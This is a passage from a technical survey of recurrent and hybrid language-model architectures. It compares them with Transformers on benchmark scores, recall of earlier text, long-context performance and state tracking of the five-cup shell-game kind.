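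Models with a fixed decay had almost no recall in these tests, even with attention layers added. This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' claim that hybrids like the Ring-linear models, whose linear layers also have a fixed decay, retrieve information better than pure softmax models. They cite another laboratory's results for this claim. Wang and colleagues' models were much smaller and were trained on at most 100 billion tokens, which may be too little for the attention layers to make up for the recurrent layers' poor recall.

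*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares models with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens. The Transformer's loss was 2.750 nats and pure Mamba-2's was 2.758. Replacing one Mamba-2 layer with attention lowered the loss to 2.741, below both. Equal numbers of each layer gave the best result, 2.725. The first attention layer therefore lowered the loss by 0.017 nats, and the next six together lowered it by only 0.016. A version that ran half-sized attention and Mamba-2 side by side in a few layers reached 2.728. It used about as little attention as the hybrid with five Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, which reached 2.735.

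The position of the attention layers also matters. In Bae and colleagues' tests, putting an attention layer first made a hybrid worse than either pure model, and the middle was the best place for a single one. Merrill and colleagues found it slightly better to spread several attention layers evenly than to cluster them in the middle, with 0.669 against 0.672 bits per byte at 1 billion parameters. Developers who convert a trained Transformer into a hybrid, to avoid training one from scratch, must also choose which layers keep attention. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, argue that layers cannot be rated separately, because two may do the same job and the model may need only one of them. Their method gives every layer an adjustable mix of attention and recurrence, tunes all the mixes together on retrieval exercises, and keeps attention where the model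 relies on it most.

A recurrent model with added attention can still do worse than a Transformer. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, a three-to-one Mamba-2 hybrid beat the Transformer at most sizes but did worse at 1 billion parameters, scoring 0.698 bits per byte to the Transformer's 0.682. All their Gated DeltaNet hybrids beat the Transformer at that size.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with the existing Olmo 3. In Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention over the latest 4,096 tokens, and the rest use full attention. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers and replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet. The comparison is therefore between recurrence and sliding-window attention, not between recurrence and full attention.

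Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl web pages with 35 percent fewer tokens and matched its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. Not all other abilities improved. The table gives scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a later stage on a different mix of data.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
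| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

Before mid-training, the hybrid trailed the Transformer by 2.5 points on code and 1.7 on general questions, despite its lower loss, but afterwards it led in every group.

The recurrent layers were not the only difference between the models:

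- Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. The hybrid is slightly narrower, with 30 heads per layer instead of 32.
- Its pretraining data was the improved mix that the institute had prepared for the larger Olmo 3 32B.
- Its learning rate followed a smooth curve, whereas Olmo 3's changed in stages.
- In mid-training, it had more strictly filtered data and batches twice as large, and the final model merged two separate runs.

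The better data mix could account for part of the saving in tokens. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training when they ran the hybrid on Olmo 3 7B's own mix, but this is weak evidence about the end of a 6-trillion-token run. The recovery on code is even harder to attribute, because it came in the stage where the recipes differed most. The team's smaller experiments, which changed only the architecture, also favoured the hybrid, so the recipe probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The hybrid also had fewer sudden jumps in the size of its updates during training, which may have helped it.

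On long texts, the size of the advantage depends on the method the developers used to extend the context window, such as YaRN, which rescales the rotations that mark positions, or DroPE, which removes them.

| RULER score by text length (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
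| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues report a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens. The gain is 6.0 points when both models use the same extension method, and DroPE accounts for the rest. They did not report results for Olmo 3 with DroPE, though they expect the method to suit hybrids particularly well. Olmo 3 is ahead at 4,000 tokens, where its windowed layers cover nearly the whole text.

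The hybrid's lead also shrank on some tests when Merrill and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions and reason at length. After training on reasoning examples, the hybrid scored 80.5 percent on MMLU to the Transformer's 74.9, but 55.2 to the Transformer's 57.6 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. They used Olmo 3's training recipe, and the hybrid might do better with one designed for it. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply under some software settings, apparently because small rounding errors build up as the state passes from token to token. Settings that avoided the drop made the model much slower at first, although later software recovered much of the speed.

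### Pure recurrent models at 7 billion parameters and above

Nvidia's Mamba-2 is the only large model without attention that has a matched Transformer for comparison. Merrill and colleagues tested two of the others, Falcon Mamba 7B (which uses the original Mamba's layers) and xLSTM 7B.

| | Falcon Mamba 7B | xLSTM 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 33.7 | 18.3 | 54.6 |
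| Code | 14.6 | 3.1 | 30.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.2 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 81.9 | 61.1 | 77.7 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 80.9 | 19.7 | 68.8 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 68.2 | 28.6 | 94.9 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 23.8 | 12.4 | 84.1 |

Falcon Mamba was trained with about as much compute as Olmo 3. It is better at predicting how ordinary text continues, but much worse at mathematics, code and long-text retrieval. The gaps in mathematics and code may well come from the training data, since mid-training alone more than doubled Olmo 3's mathematics score. The retrieval gap is more likely to come from the architecture, because Nvidia also found a retrieval gap between models trained on the same data. At 4,000 tokens, its pure Mamba-2 model scored 52.1 percent on RULER, while its Transformer scored 77.6 percent.

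Some of these scores look too low to be right. xLSTM 7B scored 19.7 percent on LAMBADA, while Wang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer scored 47 percent after training on only 100 billion tokens, which suggests a fault in the test set-up. Merrill and colleagues had to run xLSTM on older software because it did not work with the current version. Falcon Mamba solved 37.5 percent of one set of short Python problems but 0.1 percent of another, and the lower score probably reflects the format of its answers.

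The comparison does not include the largest RWKV-7 model, which has 13.3 billion parameters. That model's compression results are good, but they don't include a Transformer trained on the same data for comparison.

### Which released models use recurrent layers?

Several of the best-known families of open-weight models are now hybrids.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Share of recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
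| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 in 4 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 of 93 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | Mamba-2 | 85 percent |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 (Ant Group) | Linear attention with fixed decay | 7 in 8 |

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the layout of Qwen3.5, and Merrill and colleagues describe Nemotron 3 Nano. Kimi K3 is by far the largest of the four. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* show that it uses full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one. Like Nvidia's hybrid, K3 does not encode positions separately. SGLang, which makes software for running such models, explains that the recurrent layers supply this information.

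Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the model keeps all 69 recurrent layers and changes the other 24 to sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some earlier tokens. This change moves Moonshot further from full attention.

A laboratory may adopt recurrence to save memory, so adoption is only weak evidence that recurrence improves prediction. Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that this figure also includes the effects of changes to the connections between layers, the feed-forward networks, the data and the training recipe.

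At least one laboratory, the Chinese company MiniMax, has gone back to full attention. Its MiniMax-01 and M1 models were hybrids with about seven linear-attention layers per full-attention layer, but its M2 model of October 2025 uses full attention in every layer. Its developers explained that the hybrids had kept up on standard benchmarks but fell behind on multi-step reasoning at larger scale. They also found the software for running linear attention less mature.

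## How well do recurrent models recall earlier text?

Nvidia's pure Mamba models matched a Transformer on common-sense questions but made mistakes when looking up a phone number in a list they had just read. Either the state was too small to hold the list, or the models had not learned to use its full capacity. Recurrent models have both problems, and neither has much effect on average perplexity.

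### The storage limit

A recurrent model can use earlier text only through its state. If two texts leave it in the same state, it will continue both in the same way, so it can copy at most one of them correctly. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose the state has b bits and each text is a random sequence of n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. There are then 2^b possible states and V^n possible texts, so

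share of texts copied correctly ≤ 2^b / V^n.

More parameters or a better update rule cannot raise this limit, because neither adds room in the state.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each random token carries about 15.6 bits (log2 50,000). A recurrent state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, enough for about 2,050 such tokens. Each additional token divides the largest possible share of sequences copied correctly by 50,000, so the best possible result drops from perfect copying to almost certain failure within a token or two.

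Real states are much larger. One Gated DeltaNet layer of Olmo Hybrid holds 8.8 million bits, enough in principle to store about 567,000 random tokens. Ordinary text needs fewer bits per token because much of it is predictable. The theorem therefore guarantees failure only on texts far longer than the ones recurrent models fail on in practice.

A Transformer also has to store the text, but its KV cache grows with every token. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer can copy very long texts. The model takes the last m tokens it has written, finds the same tokens in the original, and writes the token that followed them there. This method can fail only if some sequence of m tokens occurs twice. For a random text of n tokens drawn from a vocabulary of V, the probability of such a repeat is below n²/V^m. For 1,000 random letters from an alphabet of 26, this upper bound is 8 percent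 with m = 5 and 0.3 percent with m = 6.

### Copying in practice

Jelassi and colleagues then trained Transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while the best Transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

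The storage limit can't explain Mamba's failure. A string of 100 letters carries 470 bits, and two of Mamba's channels, each storing 16 numbers of 16 bits, can hold that. Mamba apparently learned a way of copying that worked only at the trained lengths. The best Transformer seems to have learned the lookup procedure from the proof, with m at about five. Its accuracy fell when a string contained the same sequence of five or more letters twice, but not when the repeated sequence was shorter.

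The researchers also tested pretrained Pythia and Mamba models, which share their training data and tokenizer. They gave each model two copies of a passage and the first word of a third copy, which it had to complete. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba's loss on the Pile is 0.47 nats lower. When the researchers shuffled the words of the passage, both kinds of model did worse, but Mamba's performance fell further, and even the largest Mamba copied no shuffled string of length 300 correctly. Shuffled text is harder to compress, so shuffling hurts performance more in a model with a fixed-size state.

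### Why perplexity hides recall errors

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, looked for the tokens on which attention and other architectures differ. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, using attention, RWKV-4 and several convolution-based designs. They picked out the tokens that a model could predict by associative recall. For example, if a text mentions "Tim Rice" and later contains "Tim" again, a model can predict "Rice" by recalling the earlier pair. They counted a pair only if it occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data, to exclude common pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorise in training.

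These repeated rare pairs accounted for 6.4 percent of tokens but for 82 percent of the average gap between attention and the other designs. At about 355 million parameters, the comparison between the Transformer and RWKV-4 looks like this, with losses in nats:

| Tokens | Share of text | Transformer | RWKV-4 | Difference | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rare pairs | 6.4% | 0.69 | 1.34 | +0.65 | +0.042 |
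| All others | 93.6% | 2.36 | 2.35 | −0.01 | −0.009 |

The two effects add up to 0.033 nats, close to the measured gap between perplexities of 9.44 and 9.79. Those perplexities show only that RWKV-4 was slightly worse on average. It was as good as the Transformer on most of the text, but where the text repeated a rare pair, it typically gave the right token a probability of 26 percent, compared with the Transformer's 50 percent.

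Equal perplexity can hide poor recall. RWKV-4 would have matched the Transformer's perplexity, without any improvement in recall, if its loss on all other tokens had been about 0.044 nats lower than the Transformer's. Making a model larger also does little to fix poor recall. A Transformer with 70 million parameters predicted repeated pairs better than Hyena, a convolution-based model with 1.4 billion.

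Arora and colleagues also tested whether recall caused the gap. They added attention to three layers of a convolution-based model, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the Transformer's 9.44. When they added attention at randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity rose to 12.94.

RWKV-4 has a tiny state and a fixed decay, so newer designs might have solved the problem. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) repeated the analysis with four newer designs in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. Each model had about 340 million parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. This text differs from the Pile and was split with another tokenizer, and repeated rare pairs made up only 1.7 percent of its tokens. The last four columns show how much higher each recurrent model's loss was than the Transformer's.

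| Tokens | Transformer | Gated linear attention | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rare pairs | 0.89 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| All others | 2.39 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is still worse than the Transformer at recall, but the gap is much smaller than RWKV-4's. RWKV-4 narrowly failed to beat the Transformer on perplexity, but KDA does beat it, with an average loss about 0.018 nats lower.

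The deficit also grows with distance. When the first occurrence of the pair was at least 512 tokens back, KDA's loss was 0.33 nats higher than the Transformer's. Such tokens make up 0.3 percent of the text, so this gap adds only about 0.001 nats to the average loss. Siems and colleagues found that two identical training runs can differ by 0.002 nats, so perplexity on ordinary text could not reliably show the gap.

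### Finding facts in documents

Lahoti and colleagues' Mamba-3 study shows the same split between perplexity and recall in models with equal training. All of its recurrent models with 1.5 billion parameters had lower perplexity than its Transformer. The table gives percent accuracy on SWDE and FDA, two tests of extracting facts from documents, and on a test of finding a number hidden in unrelated text.

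| Model | SWDE | FDA | Hidden number, 2,048 tokens | Hidden number, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7 | 28.3 | 93.8 | 49.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Mamba-3, basic | 28.5 | 23.4 | 95.4 | 50.6 |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 36.3 | 29.3 | 86.0 | 40.4 |

On FDA, the Transformer scored twice as high as the best recurrent model. Perplexity doesn't reliably predict recall among the recurrent models either, since the basic Mamba-3 predicts text better than Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet but came last on both extraction tests. Adding one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers raised the scores to 58.5 on SWDE and 65.9 on FDA, above the Transformer's. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use recurrent layers mostly in such hybrids.

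The Transformer's lead was much smaller on questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, it scored 67.5 percent and the basic Mamba-3 scored 64.5. But a model may know the answers to trivia questions from training, and the wording of a question often differs from that of the passage. To separate these factors, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in the document with a different one. When asked the original question, their Transformer gave the replacement answer 16.4 percent of the time and KDA 14.4 percent. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8 and 60.3 percent. The Transformer's advantage is largest when the prompt repeats the document's exact wording, so a benchmark of ordinary questions can fail to show most of it.

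### Recalling random pairs

Tests on real text measure recall together with knowledge and reading ability. To isolate recall, Arora and colleagues designed a test called multi-query associative recall. The model reads a list of random key-value pairs, such as A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2. Some of the keys then reappear in a different order, and the model must give the value for each. If it reads C, A and F, the correct answers are 6, 4 and 1.

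Earlier versions of this test required models to recall only one value and used a small vocabulary, often fewer than 50 tokens. Convolution-based models solved them perfectly, so their recall looked as good as attention's. With several queries and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, attention solved the task at every length up to 512 tokens with vectors of 64 numbers, whereas RWKV-4 and the convolution-based models needed vectors with at least about as many numbers as the text had tokens.

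RWKV-7 recalls earlier text much better. Peng and colleagues trained two-layer versions of different widths and reported the best result from three learning rates. A tick means accuracy above 99 percent.

| Width | Numbers in the state | 64 pairs, 512 tokens | 128 pairs, 1,024 tokens | 256 pairs, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,192 | 98.43% | 95.01% | 72.93% |
| 128 | 16,384 | ✓ | ✓ | 94.97% |
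| 256 | 32,768 | ✓ | ✓ | 98.97% |
| 512 | 65,536 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Peng and colleagues use the 72.93 percent result to estimate how densely the state stores information. The model recalled about 187 of the 256 pairs. They count 24 bits for each pair, 12 for the key and 12 for the value, because keys and values each come from a set of 4,096 tokens. The state therefore stores 4,481 bits in 8,192 numbers, or 0.547 bits per number.

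This count is generous because the test uses only keys that were in the list and each query supplies the key, so a correct answer demonstrates only the 12 bits of the value. Counting only those bits gives a density of 0.27 bits per number. By either count, the model used only a small part of the 16 or 32 bits each number takes up in memory, which is why recall fails long before the storage limit.

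### How recall grows with the state

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, explain what takes up most of that room. They studied a one-layer Mamba without gates or other non-linear parts, which is plain linear attention after a short convolution. Like token shift in RWKV, the convolution lets the layer store a value under the token before it. Without the convolution, the model could not do the task at all.

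A large vocabulary has too many tokens for all their keys to be perpendicular to each other, so training produces keys that are nearly perpendicular. Each of the other stored values adds only a little to the answer, which is correct as long as the right token still has the highest score. Koren and colleagues confirmed this by converting a trained model's state back into a table of keys and values. The state looked random, but the table closely matched the list in the model's input.

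In the worst case, the unwanted contributions all point the same way, and their sum grows in proportion to the number of facts. Usually they partly cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root. For F facts and a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of a correct answer is then approximately

Φ(√(M/F) − √(2 ln V)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. M is the model's width times the number of state entries per channel, so it is proportional to the size of the state. The formula assumes many facts.

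With a vocabulary of 1,024, the second term is 3.72. The model answers about half the queries correctly when M is 14 times the number of facts, and about 98 percent when M is 33 times the number. With a vocabulary of 50,000, M must be about 45 times the number of facts to reach 98 percent. The memory needed therefore grows by only about a third when the vocabulary is 49 times as large, but it doubles when the number of facts doubles. Koren and colleagues also proved that, for any model with a fixed state and a fixed number of bits per entry, the required state grows at least in proportion to F × ln V.

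Recall in these experiments depended only on the number of layers multiplied by the state size of each layer, so adding layers helps as much as enlarging the state. Dividing a layer into heads helps only if every head has its own keys and queries, which adds parameters. Sharing keys and queries between heads, as Mamba-2 does, gives the same recall as a single large head. Sharing values gives worse recall, which is consistent with Mamba-2's higher perplexity when its heads share values.

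The formula fits simplified models trained on artificial lists. The full Mamba follows a curve of the same shape, but Koren and colleagues had to adjust a constant to fit it. They also report the best of several training runs at each size, because they wanted to measure what a model can store rather than how reliably it learns to do so.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found nearly the same pattern in linear attention and DeltaNet. With a vocabulary of 8,192, these models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. If the memory needed per pair grows in proportion to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, a vocabulary of 32,768 should need about 37 numbers per pair, and they measured 36. Changing the number of parameters or the shape of the heads made little difference when the state stayed the same size.

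### Room that training leaves unused

At 36 numbers per pair, a single layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models should be able to recall about 3,600 pairs. They tested this prediction by training single layers on longer and longer lists. Given 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 and linear attention recalled 3,018. A language model has many such layers, so its state can hold most of what it would need to recall from a text of a few thousand tokens.

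Ordinary training does not teach DeltaNet to use the full capacity of its state. The researchers gave trained language models a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token in the copy. The Transformer was right 95.4 percent of the time and DeltaNet 56 percent. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50 percent, no better than if it had not seen the passage before. After further training on copying alone, it scored 99.8 percent at that length with the same state size, but its accuracy at ordinary prediction, without an earlier copy, fell from 49.4 to 22.4 percent.

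A likely reason is that recall is worth so little in training. If repeated rare pairs make up 1.7 percent of tokens, a model can lower its loss more by improving at almost anything else. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore changed the last 20 percent of training in two ways:

- They copied some passages, 64 tokens long on average, to a later place in the same text, which raised the share of repeated rare pairs to 2.86 percent.
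- They gave up to five times the normal weight to tokens that the model predicted much better with the full text than with at most 512 tokens of it.

Together, the two changes raised the four recurrent designs' average accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on SWDE and FDA and by 5.2 points on questions about passages. All four designs' loss on distant repeated pairs fell to the level of the normally trained Transformer. A KDA model trained this way from the start scored 48.9 percent on the extraction tests, close to that Transformer's 52.1 percent.

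Although recall improved, average perplexity on LAMBADA and WikiText rose by 2.0 points for the recurrent models with both changes. The reweighting alone raised the loss on held-out web pages by 0.033 nats, as much as KDA's lead over the stronger Transformer in Siems and colleagues' largest comparison. A developer who chose between training methods by perplexity would have rejected the one that gave better recall. The recall gains were uneven, and accuracy collapsed on some tests with hidden numbers. The same training also improved the Transformer, so comparing the recurrent models with a normally trained Transformer overstates their relative performance.

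The ability to forget seems to help recurrent models predict text but hinder exact recall. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention got 91.4 percent right and KDA only 48.5 percent, though their states were the same size. Many of KDA's channels failed to learn a decay factor close enough to one, so they kept erasing what the layer had stored. On ordinary text, however, KDA was the best of the recurrent designs and the only one to beat the Transformer's average loss.

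### The order of a prompt

A model with limited memory has to select what to keep as it processes text. If the question comes before the document, the model can keep only the information needed to answer it, but if the document comes first, the model must keep every fact that somebody might ask about.

Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short sequence in a random string of up to 30 tokens and write what followed it. On strings longer than those in training, Mamba did poorly when the short sequence came after the string, but it was perfect when the sequence came first, and did better than some of the Transformers.

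Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, relate this to a classic problem in computer science, in which a program reads two sets in sequence and must determine whether they share an element. The program must remember the first set while it reads the second, so if one set has 5 elements and the other 500, it needs to remember 5 elements instead of 500 when the smaller set comes first. The recurrent models they trained on this problem were more accurate when the smaller set came first, and the difference tended to be largest for models with small states.

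Order can matter just as much in practice. Peng and colleagues raised RWKV-4's F1 score by about 31 points by rearranging the prompt. But a user can't always put the question first, for example when they ask a second question about the same document later in a conversation.

Arora and colleagues' solution is to put the document and the question in the prompt twice, so that the question comes before the second copy of the document. This raised the average score of 16 recurrent models on six recall tests by 11.0 points. It also doubles the length of the prompt, which is a smaller burden for a recurrent model than for a Transformer.

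| Model | Training tokens | Score, read once (%) | Score, read twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++, 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Mamba, 1.3 billion | 50 billion | 34.7 | 46.5 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 300 billion | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 300 billion | 48.9 | 58.8 |

The Transformer improved too, by 10.0 points. It also reads from left to right, so on the first reading it processes the document without knowing the question. Reading twice makes recurrent models more useful, but it narrowed the gap between the two equally trained models only from 13.1 to 11.3 points.

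### Beyond the trained length

A recurrent model can process a text of any length without running out of memory, but Huang (2024), in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, found that state-space and linear recurrent models perform worse on long texts, much as attention models do.

Loss can even rise later in a text, as it did for RWKV-7's World models, but not its Pile models, after about 10,000 tokens of a book. A model can still recall earlier text after its loss begins to rise. Peng and colleagues also tested recall by hiding a key phrase in a long text that otherwise repeated a single sentence. The World model with 1.5 billion parameters retrieved the phrase every time in texts of up to 19,600 tokens, nearly twice the length at which its loss on books began to rise. The model with 2.9 billion parameters did so in texts of up to 35,000 tokens. The test is easy because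 the state has to store almost nothing besides the phrase, so the failures on longer texts are unlikely to come from a lack of room in the state.

Further training on long texts helps. After Peng and colleagues trained the two models on sequences of 128,000 tokens, the smaller one was reliable up to 29,000 tokens and the larger one did not clearly deteriorate until about 50,000. For RWKV-4, they had doubled the training length three times, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and the average loss on the Pile fell as the context grew.

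Transformers often fail more abruptly than recurrent models beyond their trained length. In the Mamba-3 study, the Transformer found every hidden number at its trained length of 2,048 tokens and none at twice that length, where the basic Mamba-3 still found half. After Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models to copy passages of up to 4,096 tokens, the Transformer's accuracy was 3 percent at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet's was still 62 percent at 16,384. Both Transformers mark positions by rotating keys and queries, and longer distances produce rotations that did not occur in training. Jelassi and colleagues' best Transformer, which marks positions differently, copied strings 20 times as long as those it had trained on, so the weakness is not inherent to attention.

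## Can recurrent models solve problems that Transformers cannot?

Attention is better at recall, but recurrence may have an advantage in state tracking, which means following how a situation changes through a sequence of updates.

### A shell game with five cups

Five cups stand in a row with a different object under each. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, moves the object that started in position 1 to position 5. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 3. A program that reads from left to right needs little memory to track the objects, because there are only 120 possible arrangements and it can update the current one at every swap. A Transformer instead has to work out the result of all the swaps in a fixed number of layers.

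*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same problem occurs in code that swaps the values of variables. It also occurs in chess if the record gives only the starting and target square of each move.

Complexity theory describes the difficulty in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates that a signal must pass through one after another.

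- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. Each gate may take any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are on.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Each gate takes only a few inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

The shell game is in NC1 because two consecutive swaps can be merged into a single rearrangement, like the steps of a parallel scan. Merging in pairs reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. Barrington proved in the 1980s that the game with five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC1, so a TC0 circuit for it would mean that TC0 and NC1 are equal. TC0 circuits can solve the game with four or fewer objects.

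Earlier work showed that a Transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length. Such a Transformer therefore cannot track five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps, unless TC0 equals NC1. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a long-standing open question.

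The result does not rule out a Transformer succeeding at any fixed length. Merging a million swaps in pairs takes only 20 rounds, so a deep Transformer might do it if each round needed only a few layers. Training might still not find such a solution.

### Why early Mamba has the same limit

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4 and Mamba are also limited to TC0. The state in these models is a sum of all the inputs so far, each multiplied by the transition matrices of every later step. The hard part is computing these long products. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each product reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers within each channel, which TC0 circuits can do. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and TC0 circuits can compute its powers too. The argument for diagonal matrices also covers Mamba-2 and RWKV-6.

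The result of a shell game depends on the order of the swaps, but diagonal matrices give the same product in any order. To overcome this limit, a model with linear updates needs a non-diagonal matrix that can move content between channels. The matrix must also depend on the input, so that different swaps move different content. Merrill and colleagues showed that one layer with unrestricted matrices of this kind can track the game at any length. A parallel scan can still combine the layer's steps.

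They then trained several models to read sequences of rearrangements of five objects and give the combined rearrangement after each token. A traditional recurrent network and a version of S4 with input-dependent matrices exceeded 90 percent accuracy with one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. This also happened on a related puzzle that TC0 circuits can solve, so the theorem explains only part of their difficulty.

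### Turning an average into a swap

The delta rule multiplies the old state by I − a_t k_t k_t^T, a matrix that is not diagonal and does depend on the current token. But as long as a_t is at most 1, it cannot perform a swap. In the Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues illustrate this with the key k = (1, −1)/√2:

| a_t | Rows of the matrix | Stored numbers (8, 2) become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | (5, 5) |
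| 2 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (2, 8) |

With a_t = 1, the matrix replaces both numbers with their average, and no later step can recover the originals. Doubling the delta-rule term, so that a_t = 2, makes the matrix swap the numbers instead. The matrix multiplies any vector along the key by 1 − a_t, which is one of its eigenvalues. This eigenvalue is 0 for the average and −1 for the swap, so researchers describe the doubling as allowing negative eigenvalues.

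To swap cups 1 and 3 out of five, the key has 1/√2 in position 1, −1/√2 in position 3 and zeros elsewhere. A single layer can therefore follow any sequence of swaps. If each token can stand for any of the 120 rearrangements of the cups, one layer of Gated DeltaNet is not enough at fixed precision, but Siems and colleagues list four layers as sufficient.

Many released hybrids lack the mechanism in this example. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not allow negative eigenvalues, and Nvidia's hybrids use Mamba-2, whose matrices are diagonal. Olmo Hybrid does allow negative eigenvalues.

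### RWKV-7 and Mamba-3

Peng and colleagues proved that RWKV-7 can track swaps of five objects with one layer and recognise every regular language with a fixed number of layers. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Tracking the swaps is one example, and it needs 120 states, one for each possible order of the five objects.

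A single RWKV-7 update cannot make every possible change to the state. The proof therefore breaks the combined change for a block of tokens into simple steps, such as swapping two entries or copying one over another, and applies one step per token. According to a comparison by Siems and colleagues, this takes four layers and may require updates that enlarge the state, which can make a model unstable.

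The released RWKV-7 models allow only part of the range of negative eigenvalues, because Peng and colleagues found that training became unstable otherwise. If all channels share one decay factor and one replacement rate, the lowest possible eigenvalue is about 0.545 − 1 = −0.455. Such a model shrinks a stored quantity to less than half its size whenever it reverses the quantity's sign, so the proof does not show that the released models can track a long shell game.

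Mamba-3 can instead use its rotations to track parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones). Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones, scoring them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
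| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

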